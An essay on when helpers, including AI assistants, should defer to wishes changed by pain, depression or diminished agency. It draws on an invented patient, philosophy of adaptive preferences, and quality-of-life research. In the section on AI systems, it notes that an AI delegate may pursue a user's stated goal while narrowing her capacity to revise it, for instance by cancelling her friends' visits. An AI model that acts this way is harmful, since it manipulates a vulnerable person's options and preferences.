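# Deferring to Preferences That Changed Because of Suffering or Diminished Agency

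## What does it mean for suffering to change what someone wants?

Illness, pain and despair can change what a person wants. A sociable person may come to want solitude, or someone who feared death may ask to die. Doctors, relatives, courts and now AI systems then have to decide how far to follow the new wish. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have studied parts of this problem for decades, in work on topics such as preference change, autonomy and mental capacity. In this literature, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, shown by what a person says, chooses or would choose. Deference means letting a person's stated wish settle what the helper does. Under medical ethics and law, helpers should generally defer to adults about their own lives, but suffering can damage the abilities that justify this deference.

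An invented person will make the problem concrete. Ana is forty, works for an insurance company and runs marathons. She develops chronic back pain and, some months later, depression. She has an AI assistant that can send her email and manage her calendar. Over the next two years:

1. She stops caring about running and takes up writing.
2. She refuses a place on a rehabilitation programme because "nothing will help".
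3. She tells the assistant to resign her job and cancel her friends' visits.
4. She says she wants to die.

Ana's combination of chronic pain and depression is common. Aaron, Ravyts and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety Among Adults With Chronic Pain*, pooled 376 studies covering 347,468 people in 50 countries and estimated that 39.3% of adults with chronic pain have depression. By that estimate, most adults with chronic pain don't have depression, so pain alone is a poor reason to doubt what someone wants.

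### Four kinds of change

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), define a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Many economists have treated preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), reject that view and hold that a preference is a state of mind that causes choices and can therefore explain them. Anyone trying to help Ana needs something like their view, because if her preference were only the pattern of her refusals, there would be no underlying state of mind to ask her about.

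Ana may be staying home because her options have changed. A run used to take her an hour, and now it leaves her in bed for two days. She may love running exactly as much as before, and if she could run without pain again, she would.

Ana may instead have learned something. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a choice between two lottery tickets. You are indifferent until you find out that the left one has won, and then you strongly prefer it. You wanted a winning ticket all along, so only a derived preference has changed, meaning one that rests on a deeper preference and a belief. Similarly, Ana might turn down rehabilitation after reading about a well-run trial with very poor results.

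Ana's values may have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call this fundamental preference change. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of a loved one and stops caring for social life. The news changes what the person values without giving them a reason to think social life is worth less. Ana's turn to writing could be like this, or it could be gentler. She may have tried writing because she cannot run, found that she loves it, and would continue even if the pain went away.

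Finally, suffering may damage her ability to imagine and weigh options. Ratcliffe (2020) argues in *Psychiatric Euthanasia, Mental Capacity, and a Sense of the Possible* that a severely depressed person may seem to choose one option over another when she cannot contemplate the other at all. He contrasts this with an ordinary loss, such as the end of a career. The office, the train and the stack of papers no longer mean anything to the person, but she can still imagine caring about other work. In severe depression, he argues, a person loses all sense that anything could change for the better. One respondent to a questionnaire he ran with colleagues wrote, "Everything I ever wanted to do with my life before seemed impossible now."

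This four-way sorting is finer than the one Strohmaier and Messerli use. In one standard version of decision theory, they also count a change in the available acts and outcomes as fundamental change. It helps to distinguish this from a change in the person's underlying wants when deciding how to help, because a new option can undo a change in what is available but may not affect those wants.

### Why one sentence fits all four

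Decision theorists model a choice like Ana's refusal of rehabilitation by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Strohmaier and Messerli do this for a student deciding whether to apply to a university, and their figures also work for Ana. Suppose she thinks the programme has a 40% chance of working. Getting better is worth 20 to her even after the effort, wasted effort is worth −10, and staying at home is worth 0. Joining then scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so she joins. Each kind of change can reverse that decision.

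| What changed | The new sum for joining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Options: every session now brings on pain that costs her 8 | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (−18) | −6 |
| Information: she learns that one patient in five improves | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) | −4 |
| Values: she cares less about mobility, so improvement is worth 10 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) | −2 |
| Ability: she cannot picture improving, so only wasted effort enters | −10 | −10 |

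The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Ana refuses in every row, and in each she could say "nothing will help". She might mean that the sessions would exhaust her, that the odds are bad, that the programme offers nothing she still wants, or that she cannot conceive of being better. We can't tell from her words alone which of these led her to rank refusing first.

Asking for her reasons helps less than one would hope. Ratcliffe points out that a person who cannot entertain an option may still give good reasons against it, but those reasons did not produce the refusal, and answering them will not change it. By contrast, someone who merely thinks the odds are one in five should become more hopeful when shown a trial with better results. One author Ratcliffe quotes was told that the pain would pass but could not believe it at the time, and later agreed that it was true.

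The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker raised a more radical worry in 1977, arguing that we need not suppose that values change at all. They claimed that stable tastes, combined with changing prices and information, could explain even heroin addiction, if the addict is producing an underlying good called "euphoria" at rising cost. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin is known to interfere with the brain, and that if preferences are states realised in the brain, it would be surprising if no deep preferences changed. They list sleep deprivation, brain damage, pregnancy and growing up as other likely causes. The last two matter for Ana because they are healthy changes of value that also involve the brain, so showing that depression has altered her brain is not enough to show that it has damaged her judgement.

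Ana's four wishes also don't match the four kinds of change one to one. She may have given up running because she can no longer imagine enjoying it, so her wish to write isn't necessarily a sign of new values. A wish to die can follow from an accurate view of a painful future as well as from damage. Several causes can also act at once. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* draws on a list by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues of what changes preferences: habit, satiation, bodily drives, maturation, conditioning, social influence and deliberate attempts to change one's own tastes. Two years of illness could involve most of these.

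### Diminished agency

The fourth kind of change is a form of diminished agency in which a person is less able to imagine options, weigh them, or act on what they care about. Some experimental evidence supports the part about imagining. *Depression Accompanied by Hopelessness Is Associated with More Negative Future Thinking (2024)* describes a task in which people get one minute for each of three periods (the next week, the next year, and five to ten years ahead) to name events they think might happen to them. Depressed patients named fewer positive events than other people and about as many negative ones. This fits Ratcliffe's description of good possibilities disappearing, although someone whose prospects really are worse would also name fewer positive events.

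A person may be able to imagine something good but unable to act on it. Mendz and Kissane (2020), in *Agency, Autonomy and Euthanasia*, describe depression as breaking the usual link between judging something good and being moved to pursue it. Ana might see clearly that a friend's visit would do her good but feel no motivation to seek it. Mendz and Kissane distinguish agency from decisional capacity, the clinical standard for whether a patient can make a particular decision at a particular time. A clinician must decide yes or no, but in their view a person can meet that standard even when forces outside her control drive her choice.

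Mendz and Kissane count fatigue, existential distress and family conflict among the things that can undermine agency, and few seriously ill people avoid all of them. If every such influence disqualified a wish, hardly any patient's wishes would count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), a plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults who are free of debilitating pathologies and oppressive conditions, while complete freedom from distorting influences is an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. So it is better to think of diminished agency as a matter of degree that varies from decision to decision. Ratcliffe expects losses of possibility to affect major life decisions more than other decisions. Ana could judge her own paragraphs well and still be a poor judge of whether the next ten years hold anything for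 her.

### Her own, good for her, hers to decide

Even if a helper knows what lies behind each wish, it is still unclear what to do, because "respecting Ana's autonomy" covers several questions. Is the wish her own? Would fulfilling it be good for her? Does she have the right to decide regardless?

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two values within it. A person has nonalienation when her deep commitments determine what happens to her, and sovereignty when she has the last word. The two usually occur together, but not always. Suppose Ana has said all her life that she would fight to stay mobile, and her sister enrols her in rehabilitation over her protests. This may bring Ana's life closer to her commitments, but it denies her sovereignty because her sister has overruled her.

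Under the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known test, a wish is someone's own if, on reflection, she wants to be moved by it. The test works well for a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes, but badly for Ana, who when depressed may endorse her hopelessness as realistic. Critics have long objected that whatever distorts a desire can also distort reflection on it, and that further reflection can be distorted in the same way. Some philosophers look instead at how the wish came about. They then have to explain what makes a preference change legitimate, meaning that its origins give others no reason to discount the new preference.

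What is good for her depends on what one takes welfare to be. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish views that measure it by material conditions, by satisfied wishes, and by states of mind such as happiness. Only the second makes Ana's wishes the standard, and its defenders mostly do not mean her wishes as they stand. They mean the ones she would have with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. For someone two years into pain and depression, "in a calm mood" may exclude nearly everything she has said. Somebody else then has to guess what the calm Ana would want, and the guesser's own values have an easy way in. (The theory of adaptive preferences, which form in response to having few or bad options, is one attempt to say when such correction is justified.)

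The right to decide does not depend on the answer to either question. The meanings of autonomy that Joel Feinberg lists in *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy (1983)* include a capacity, which comes in degrees, and a sovereign authority over oneself, modelled on that of a state. He calls this authority absolute within a person's own moral boundaries. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson explains what this view implies for criminal law, which is that preventing harm to a person who voluntarily consents to it is never a good reason for a prohibition. Even this strong a doctrine leaves room to ask whether Ana's choice was voluntary enough to count, so the question about her abilities still matters.

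Her resignation shows how the answers can differ. She may have wanted for years to leave insurance and write, in which case the wish is her own. Quitting may still be bad for her if the job pays for her treatment and gets her out of bed. The decision is hers unless her condition has taken away her ability to make it. Courts and clinicians have tests for that ability, which are meant to leave a capable person free to make bad decisions.

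### Deferring, and counting a wish as evidence

A helper who defers to Ana does what she says, while one who treats her wish as evidence weighs it with everything else known about her to judge what is good for her. The two often do the same thing, since people usually know a lot about their own lives. But when they are confident that Ana is wrong, the first still does what she says, while the second may decide that other evidence outweighs her wish.

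*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)* describes deference by an AI system as yielding to people on certain decisions, possibly even when the system believes it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. It compares this to a doctor deferring to a patient while confident that the patient will choose wrongly. It also gives a case where deference could be dangerous. If an AI system running a city's electrical grid deferred to a single person who wanted it shut down, many people could die. The concern in that case is harm to others, though, while the consequences of most of what Ana asks for would fall mainly on her.

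A helper can also decline to defer to her without ignoring her. When someone says "I want to die," something is badly wrong, whichever of the four kinds of change produced the wish. A helper can also defer to some wishes and not others, accepting that Ana wants no visitors this afternoon while treating her wish never to see her friends again as a sign of how she is doing.

### Where AI systems meet the problem

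Ana's assistant first faces this question when it replies to her. If she types that nothing will help, the assistant takes a position on what she means whether it agrees or argues.

The same problem arises when an AI acts on instructions. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)*, an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated objective while progressively narrowing her capacity to revise it. Cancelling the visits could have this effect. Ratcliffe argues that other people help sustain a person's sense of what is possible, so each cancelled visit might remove something that could have changed her mind.

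A third setting is value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. A system that watched Ana for two years would record that she stays indoors and turns down help. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, doubts that preferences inferred from behaviour have automatic authority over what AI should do, partly because people prefer things that harm them and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider having the system aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. They find that this works for people who learn more but gives no answer for people whose values themselves change. The system may also help cause the change, so Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference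 change*, separate permissible preference change from manipulation.

The last setting is prediction. If Ana lost the ability to speak, a hospital might use a model trained on her messages to predict what treatment she would have chosen. The training data would include her emails from when she ran marathons, her drafts as a writer, and her messages from the nights when she said she wanted to die. Someone would have to decide which of these should guide the prediction.

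## When is a preference shaped by hardship a poor guide to a person's good?

Running has become too hard on Ana, and she no longer wants to run. Preferences that change to fit a person's options, as hers did, are called adaptive preferences. Many philosophers think they can mislead us about what is good for the person, but disagree about which ones mislead us and what has gone wrong when they do.

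### The fox and the grapes

The standard case comes from a fable by Aesop, in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and declares them sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them. It would be odd to justify his exclusion by a lack of interest that the exclusion itself produced.

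The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes and also wrongly believes they are sour. The case is harder if he knows they are sweet and simply stops wanting them, because he then has no false belief to correct and lacks nothing he wants. Elster is still troubled that a causal process the fox was unaware of adjusted his wants to what he could get. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her own wants. A Stoic who trains herself not to care about wealth may end up wanting as little as a poor person who gradually stopped caring without choosing to, but the Stoic chose the change and carried it out.

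La Fontaine ends his fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. Ana would hardly be better off lying in bed longing to run marathons, so anyone who criticizes her new wishes has to explain what she has lost by acquiring them.

### Satisfied with very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised this problem in the study of poverty and the position of women. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, retells one of Sen's examples, from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that allocated health care by dissatisfaction would have treated the men first. Sen argues that the women were satisfied with less because they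 had learned to expect less food and worse health.

Nussbaum's example is Jayamma, a labourer who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be the way things were. A survey of job satisfaction might therefore have found nothing wrong. (Silence alone doesn't show an adaptive preference, though. A worker who thinks her pay is unfair and keeps quiet to protect her job still wants better pay.)

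Sen and Nussbaum both defend the capability approach, which judges a society by what people have a real opportunity to do and be. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including nourishment, bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments. She thinks everyone is entitled to them, including people who have stopped asking for them. On her account, the adaptive preferences to discount are those for going without something on the list. A habitual preference for having those things counts in full, even if the person has never thought about it.

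Nussbaum thinks the content of a preference matters. She gives the example of educational videos from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, which make women more aware of their options. If the videos taught women to hide in the house all day instead, she argues, nobody would call the result progress. We approve of the actual videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

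Begon argues that Nussbaum's account is circular. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is supposed to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but on her account a preference is reliable only if it is for something on the list. Anyone who sincerely disagrees with the list is therefore excluded from the agreement that is supposed to justify it.

### Accounts based on autonomy

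One way to avoid the circle is to ask whether people's wants are really their own, instead of asking what they want. On Elster's account, a preference is adaptive if a person has it because her options shrank, through a process she neither directed nor noticed. This definition covers the fox, but also many people whose wishes nobody distrusts. Nussbaum gives the example of adults who once dreamed of being the best opera singer in the world. The dream may have faded without conscious thought, yet we don't trust their later career choices any less.

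Ben Colburn's narrower test handles this case by counting a preference as adaptive only if its real explanation has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. The would-be singer can say "I stopped wanting it because I wasn't good enough" and feel no urge to start again, so nothing has to stay hidden. The fox's preference does meet the condition, because he can't tell himself "I think these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on thinking they are sour. However, some people see exactly where their low expectations came from and keep them anyway. Jayamma may have been one of them, in which case her acceptance of the lower wage would not count as adaptive under Colburn's test.

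Rosa Terlazzo argues that a preference is autonomous only if the person has kept it, after reflection, while genuinely valuable alternatives were open to her. The preference may still be for something worthless. Two cases from Begon show the appeal of this test. A man who enters a religious order gives up material comforts, and a woman in a patriarchal society says that she doesn't want them. They have the same preference, but the man had other options, knew about them, and was under no pressure. Terlazzo intends the test to be respectful, because applying it means criticizing the woman's circumstances without declaring any way of life unfit for an autonomous person.

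We then need to say what makes an alternative open. A man with severe depression may not want to see a doctor, even though a clinic on his street offers free appointments. In one sense he has an excellent alternative. But if he can't take the idea of getting better seriously, he may have no alternative that he could actually weigh. Terlazzo's account is most useful for illness if we require alternatives to be open in this second sense, but then to apply it we have to find out what the man can imagine, not just list the services in his neighbourhood.

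### Khader's account

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, uses examples from gender and development work to argue that these accounts pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance. Suppose one of the Bengal widows gives her food to her children, knowing that she is starving herself, because she cares more about their health than her own. She has thought about it and would do it again. No unconscious process shaped her preference, yet an aid agency has good reason to be concerned about her hunger. Conversely, most of us never chose our taste for the food we grew up with, but that should not concern an agency. Khader concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

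In later work, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. A woman who says she needs little food, but would eat more if there were enough for everyone, has an adaptive preference, while a monk who fasts beside a full larder, and would continue however good his options were, does not. Khader also assumes that people generally want to flourish. So when someone appears to want something bad for her, Khader thinks outsiders should check whether it is the best option she has before concluding that she doesn't know her own interests.

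The condition about better circumstances is the most useful part of this definition and the hardest for Khader to justify. If flourishing were all that mattered, the monk's hunger would be as worrying as anyone else's. Leaving him alone makes sense because he chose to fast, but that reason appeals to autonomy, which Khader had hoped not to rely on.

One could accept this and combine the two approaches, so that a preference needs scrutiny only if it both threatens basic flourishing and formed without alternatives that the person could seriously consider. The depressed man's refusal would then need scrutiny if he couldn't imagine recovering, but not if he had seriously considered treatment and turned it down, even if everyone around him thought he was making a mistake. The combined test protects his freedom to choose badly, but it also leaves some harmful choices unexamined.

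### Poor guide to what?

Begon argues that much of this dispute runs together two complaints. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her own interests, so that she would be better off if she wanted something else and got it. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what she and others are entitled to. A preference can be either, both or neither:

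- A hostage who has grown attached to her kidnapper and doesn't want to leave would be better off wanting freedom and getting it. She is also entitled to it. Her preference is a poor guide to both.
- The fox would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them, but nobody owes him grapes.
- The widow who feeds her children first may be a good judge of her interests in a terrible situation. Her acceptance of hunger still gives a government no reason to send the food elsewhere.
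- A hungry person who wants food is right about both.

The widow matters most to Begon because, in her case, a government can set aside her stated contentment without thinking less of her judgement. Under Begon's test, a preference is justice-adaptive if the person formed it while lacking a minimum threshold of the central capabilities. She must have had an opportunity before her rejection of it counts as evidence about what everyone needs, but she doesn't have to value it. This is how Begon avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's account. The test also depends on what people of the time could reasonably expect. A 16th-century peasant and a 20th-century widow might have been equally malnourished and equally content, but only the widow lacked something she could reasonably have expected.

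Setting a preference aside for purposes of justice is also much less drastic than overriding it. Begon explains that in the capability approach, people's preferences help determine which opportunities belong on the list, and each person then decides which of those opportunities to use. Capability theorists mostly discount adaptive preferences when they draw up the list, so they want the widow to have enough food, but very few of them would force her to eat it.

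### "You only want that because you're ill"

Every preference has causes, including ones the person didn't choose. Ana ran marathons because she had a healthy back, and perhaps because a colleague once talked her into a race. Someone who distrusts her new wishes is likely to argue that her pain must have caused them, since she didn't want to write before her back trouble. But if unchosen causes were enough to discredit a preference, they would discredit her love of running as well as her love of writing, and we would have nothing left to compare either of them with.

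A more careful version of the argument is that the fox would have lost interest in grapes he couldn't reach whether they were sweet or sour, so his lack of interest is no evidence of how they taste. That seems right, but it only removes a reason to believe the grapes are bad. It gives us no reason to believe they are good, and we would have to taste them to find out. Similarly, if Ana would have lost interest in running whatever it was worth, her loss of interest is weak evidence that it was never worth much, but it doesn't follow that she ought to want to run again.

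Even this version assumes that a preference is evidence of something beyond itself. On the view that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, Ana's wanting to write is part of what makes writing good for her, rather than evidence that it is, however she came to want it. Someone who holds this view can still criticise a preference for resting on a false belief or for clashing with things the person wants more, but any preference can have these faults, including one formed in comfort.

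Dale Dorsey (2017) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that knowing a preference is adaptive doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. Suppose Ana joins a writing group and meets Ben, who has perfect health and has always wanted to write. They know equally well what writing involves and care about it equally. It is hard to see why her wish should count for less than his. When an adaptive preference does seem worthless, as with the fox who calls ripe grapes green, we can usually explain what is wrong with it without mentioning adaptation.

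One might reply that adaptation is at least a warning sign. A wish that formed when someone's options shrank may disappear when those options return, so it deserves a second look before anyone acts on it in a way that is hard to reverse. Dorsey could accept that, since we can re-examine a wish without giving it less weight. Begon's distinction supports a stronger reply. If Jayamma's employer had underpaid her for so long that she no longer minded, he could not cite her contentment as a reason to continue. Here the origin of the preference matters in itself, because otherwise people could reduce what they owe someone by wearing down her expectations. Dorsey's argument is therefore more convincing about what is good for Ana than about what anyone owes her.

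### Where illness fits badly

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader were writing mainly about deprivation that a fairer society could end. If Jayamma were paid properly, we could find out whether she still accepts the old wage. Ana's case is different because nobody wore her down in order to underpay her, and no reform is certain to end her spinal pain.

Begon addresses this difficulty in answering Elizabeth Barnes, who objected that the capability approach dismisses disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. Begon separates impairments that disable people because of how society treats them from those that would disable them anyway. She puts deafness in the first group, because a society that used sign language could give deaf people all the central capabilities, and chronic pain and severe paralysis in the second. The boundary shifts with technology and provision. A person who can't walk lacks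 mobility until she gets a wheelchair, and after that the main obstacle may be a building without a ramp.

Begon allows that someone in chronic pain could come to regard freedom from pain as inessential to a good life, though she thinks few people hold this view. She would still keep pain relief on the list of things everyone should have. But she adds that a paralysed person who has come to prefer intellectual pleasures may be a perfectly good judge of her own interests.

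People who fall ill as adults raise a further problem for Begon's test. Ana formed her present wishes while she lacked freedom from pain, which counts against their reliability under the test. But Begon's reason for the test is that people should have experienced an opportunity before rejecting it, and Ana lived without chronic pain for nearly forty years. Unlike most healthy people, she has experienced life both with and without it.

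Khader's condition about better circumstances also becomes harder to use. Even if Ana would go back to running if her pain vanished, that wouldn't show that writing is bad for her now. Plenty of people would leave their jobs if they won the lottery, but their preference for going to work is still sensible. When a loss is permanent, we should judge a preference by how well it serves the person, given the lives they can actually have.

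Illness can affect the person choosing as well as her options. *Before we judge the preference* (Heidarifar, 2026) addresses this more directly than the older accounts do. Heidarifar argues that clinicians tend either to override a patient's adaptive preference for her welfare or to accept it at face value, and that both responses begin too late. By the time a patient states a preference, some possibilities already don't seem like options to her. Heidarifar would have clinicians ask how the preference came to make sense to her, whether she has realistic alternatives, and what would have to change to make other options livable. The longer paper behind this proposal, *Adaptive preferences in medicine*, traces the process to the way a person's outlook and surroundings shape each other long before she meets a clinician. Heidarifar's questions don't tell a clinician when to accept a refusal, and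 Heidarifar doesn't claim that they do.

### Ana's writing and her refusal of rehabilitation

To compare the accounts, we have to fill in some facts. Suppose Ana drifted into writing without ever deciding to, and now loves it. Suppose also that the rehabilitation programme really has a 40% chance of helping, and that she refuses because she can't picture herself improving.

| Account | Her turn from running to writing | Her refusal of rehabilitation |
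|---|---|---|
| Elster | Suspect, because she lost interest in running without noticing why | Suspect if she stopped wanting recovery because she is convinced it is out of reach |
| Colburn | Sound, because she can know how it began and still love it | Possibly sound, because she may know that depression makes her hopeless and remain so |
| Terlazzo | Sound if she had other worthwhile pursuits open to her | Suspect if recovery isn't an alternative she can consider |
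| Khader | Sound, because a writer can flourish | Suspect, because it threatens her health and might change if her circumstances improved |
| Begon | Sound as a guide to her interests | A poor guide to her interests if she formed it irrationally and would gain from treatment |

Only Elster's account here casts doubt on Ana's preference for writing, and this looks like a mistake. She could satisfy his account by deciding one evening to become a writer, but it's hard to believe that her good depends on whether she made that decision. Her reasons for writing now matter more than whether she planned to start.

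The accounts divide less predictably over Ana's refusal. Colburn's test works by exposing a hidden cause, but depression can persist after its influence is exposed. The author whom Ratcliffe quotes, for instance, was told that the pain would pass and stayed hopeless. Because the test is designed to detect self-deception, it can miss the kind of refusal that most worries Ana's doctors. Terlazzo's account detects it if an alternative counts only when Ana can take it seriously. Khader's does too, but only if the programme is worth attending. If it helped one patient in fifty and left the rest in more pain, refusing would not threaten Ana's flourishing, and her decision would be reasonable even though hopelessness was a bad way to reach it.

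Suppose many patients with pain and depression refuse the programme, and a manager proposes closing it for lack of demand. Under Begon's distinction, even if each patient is right about her own interests, these refusals are poor evidence of what people in pain are entitled to, particularly if the hospital has never offered them a version they could manage. The hospital could keep Ana's place open without making her take it.

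Heidarifar's questions might then reveal a practical reason for Ana's refusal, such as sessions held across the city at eight in the morning, when her back is at its worst. She may have thought so much about the journey that she has never considered the treatment itself. Her doctors could offer an afternoon session nearer home. If she still said no, they would have learned more about why, and they would still need her consent unless she lacked the capacity to decide.

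## Are ill and disabled people right about how good their lives are?

Most tests for adaptive preferences require an outsider to judge whether a person is doing well. Outsiders often disagree with ill or disabled people about this. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, while healthy people who imagine the same lives expect them to be much worse. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this the disability paradox in 1999, after interviewing 153 people with physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. The more negative respondents often mentioned pain and fatigue, according to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*.

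Suppose Ana has had back trouble for two years. She tells her sister that her life is good, and her sister doesn't believe her. The sister may be failing to imagine a life she has never lived, or Ana may be hiding how bad things are. Health services face the same disagreement when they decide which treatments to pay for, and they need a numerical answer.

### What a year of illness is worth

Health economists give each state of health a value, usually with 1 for full health and 0 for death. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes two ways of finding this value. One is the time trade-off, in which researchers ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest of it in good health. Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked this of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel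 empties into a bag. Out of an imagined ten years, the median patient would give up 18 months. That makes 120 months with a colostomy worth the same as 102 without one, so the value is 102 ÷ 120, or 0.85.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Respondents consider a hypothetical treatment that will either cure them completely or kill them. If the highest risk of death someone would accept is 10%, their condition has a value of 0.9. Multiplying these values by years of life gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services can use to compare treatments for different diseases.

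The results depend on whose ratings the economists use. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study of people on dialysis, who need a machine to filter their blood because their kidneys have failed. The patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people rated it at 0.39. Suppose a health service can afford one of three programmes. It could keep ten people alive on dialysis for ten years, prevent kidney failure in ten people who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis, or fund eye operations that everyone agrees are worth 50 QALYs.

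| Programme | QALYs using the patients' rating | QALYs using the public's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 100 × 0.56 = 56 | 100 × 0.39 = 39 |
| Preventing kidney failure | 100 × 0.44 = 44 | 100 × 0.61 = 61 |
| Eye operations | 50 | 50 |

The patients' rating puts dialysis first and prevention last, and the public's rating reverses the order. When patients rate their lives highly, they strengthen the case for keeping them alive but weaken the case for preventing their illness. Loewenstein and Ubel report that Britain has used the general public's valuations when deciding which new drugs to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes doubts about both methods, on the grounds that their results are variable and unreliable, and mentions proposals to supplement them with measures that count every year of life equally. On such a measure, dialysis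 would score 100 here and the other two programmes zero, because only dialysis extends lives.

### Asking people how they feel

Riis and colleagues tested whether healthy people misjudge what life on dialysis is like. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random moments, and each time participants recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the healthy people guessed what their mood would be on dialysis, their average guess was −0.38, on the unpleasant side of the scale.

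The patients judged their own moods accurately but overestimated how good they would feel if they had never had kidney trouble. They guessed an average of 1.16, well above what the healthy people actually felt. Only about a third of the patients whom the researchers approached took part, but those who declined gave similar ratings on a short questionnaire, which suggests that the unhappiest were not especially likely to stay away. A weekly average can still hide bad hours. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, which covers 156 patients, many reported worse mood and fatigue after dialysis.

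Even people who have lived both with and without a condition may misjudge what it was like. *Misremembering colostomies?* describes a survey of 567 members of the public and 195 current and former colostomy patients, 100 of whom had had their normal bowel function restored. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. The paper suggests that they relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them, instead of remembering how it did. The survey compared different people, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. Even so, if Ana recovered, we shouldn't assume that she would remember her illness accurately.

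People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, give the most striking ratings. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 of them. In that survey, 72% said they were happy, though only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. If their heart stopped, 58% would not want doctors to revive them, and 7% wished for euthanasia. Assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and also did not want to be revived. So we can't infer people's wishes about treatment from how happy they say they are, or the reverse. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013 and found that nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. Those results cover only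 patients who had survived and could still communicate.

### How far people recover

None of these surveys measured how people felt before they fell ill, but in a famous study from 1978, researchers asked 29 people with spinal cord injuries how happy they had been before their accidents. They remembered their earlier happiness as 4.41 out of 5 and rated their happiness about a year after the accident at 2.96, a large fall that still left them above the middle of the scale. Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* that popular accounts are wrong to claim the study found injured people returning to their old level of happiness.

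Panel surveys do better because they interview the same people every year, including some who later become disabled. The psychologist Richard Lucas used two national panels, one of which included 679 people who became disabled and covered about seven years on either side of the onset. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports his conclusion that illness and injury strongly reduce life satisfaction, though the effect varies widely between individuals. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) is somewhat more optimistic and estimates that people recover about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. If Ana's satisfaction fell by two points, by that estimate she would end up 1 to 1.4 points below where she started.

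This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the near-normal moods of people on dialysis. With 49 pairs, Riis and colleagues could easily have missed a small difference, and kidney failure may be easier to live with than many other conditions. Hiller reads the wider literature as showing that disabled people have lower well-being on average and that the gap lasts, but that in wealthy countries they typically still lead good lives. So it would be a mistake for Ana's sister to assume that Ana must be miserable, or for a doctor to promise Ana that she will be as happy as before.

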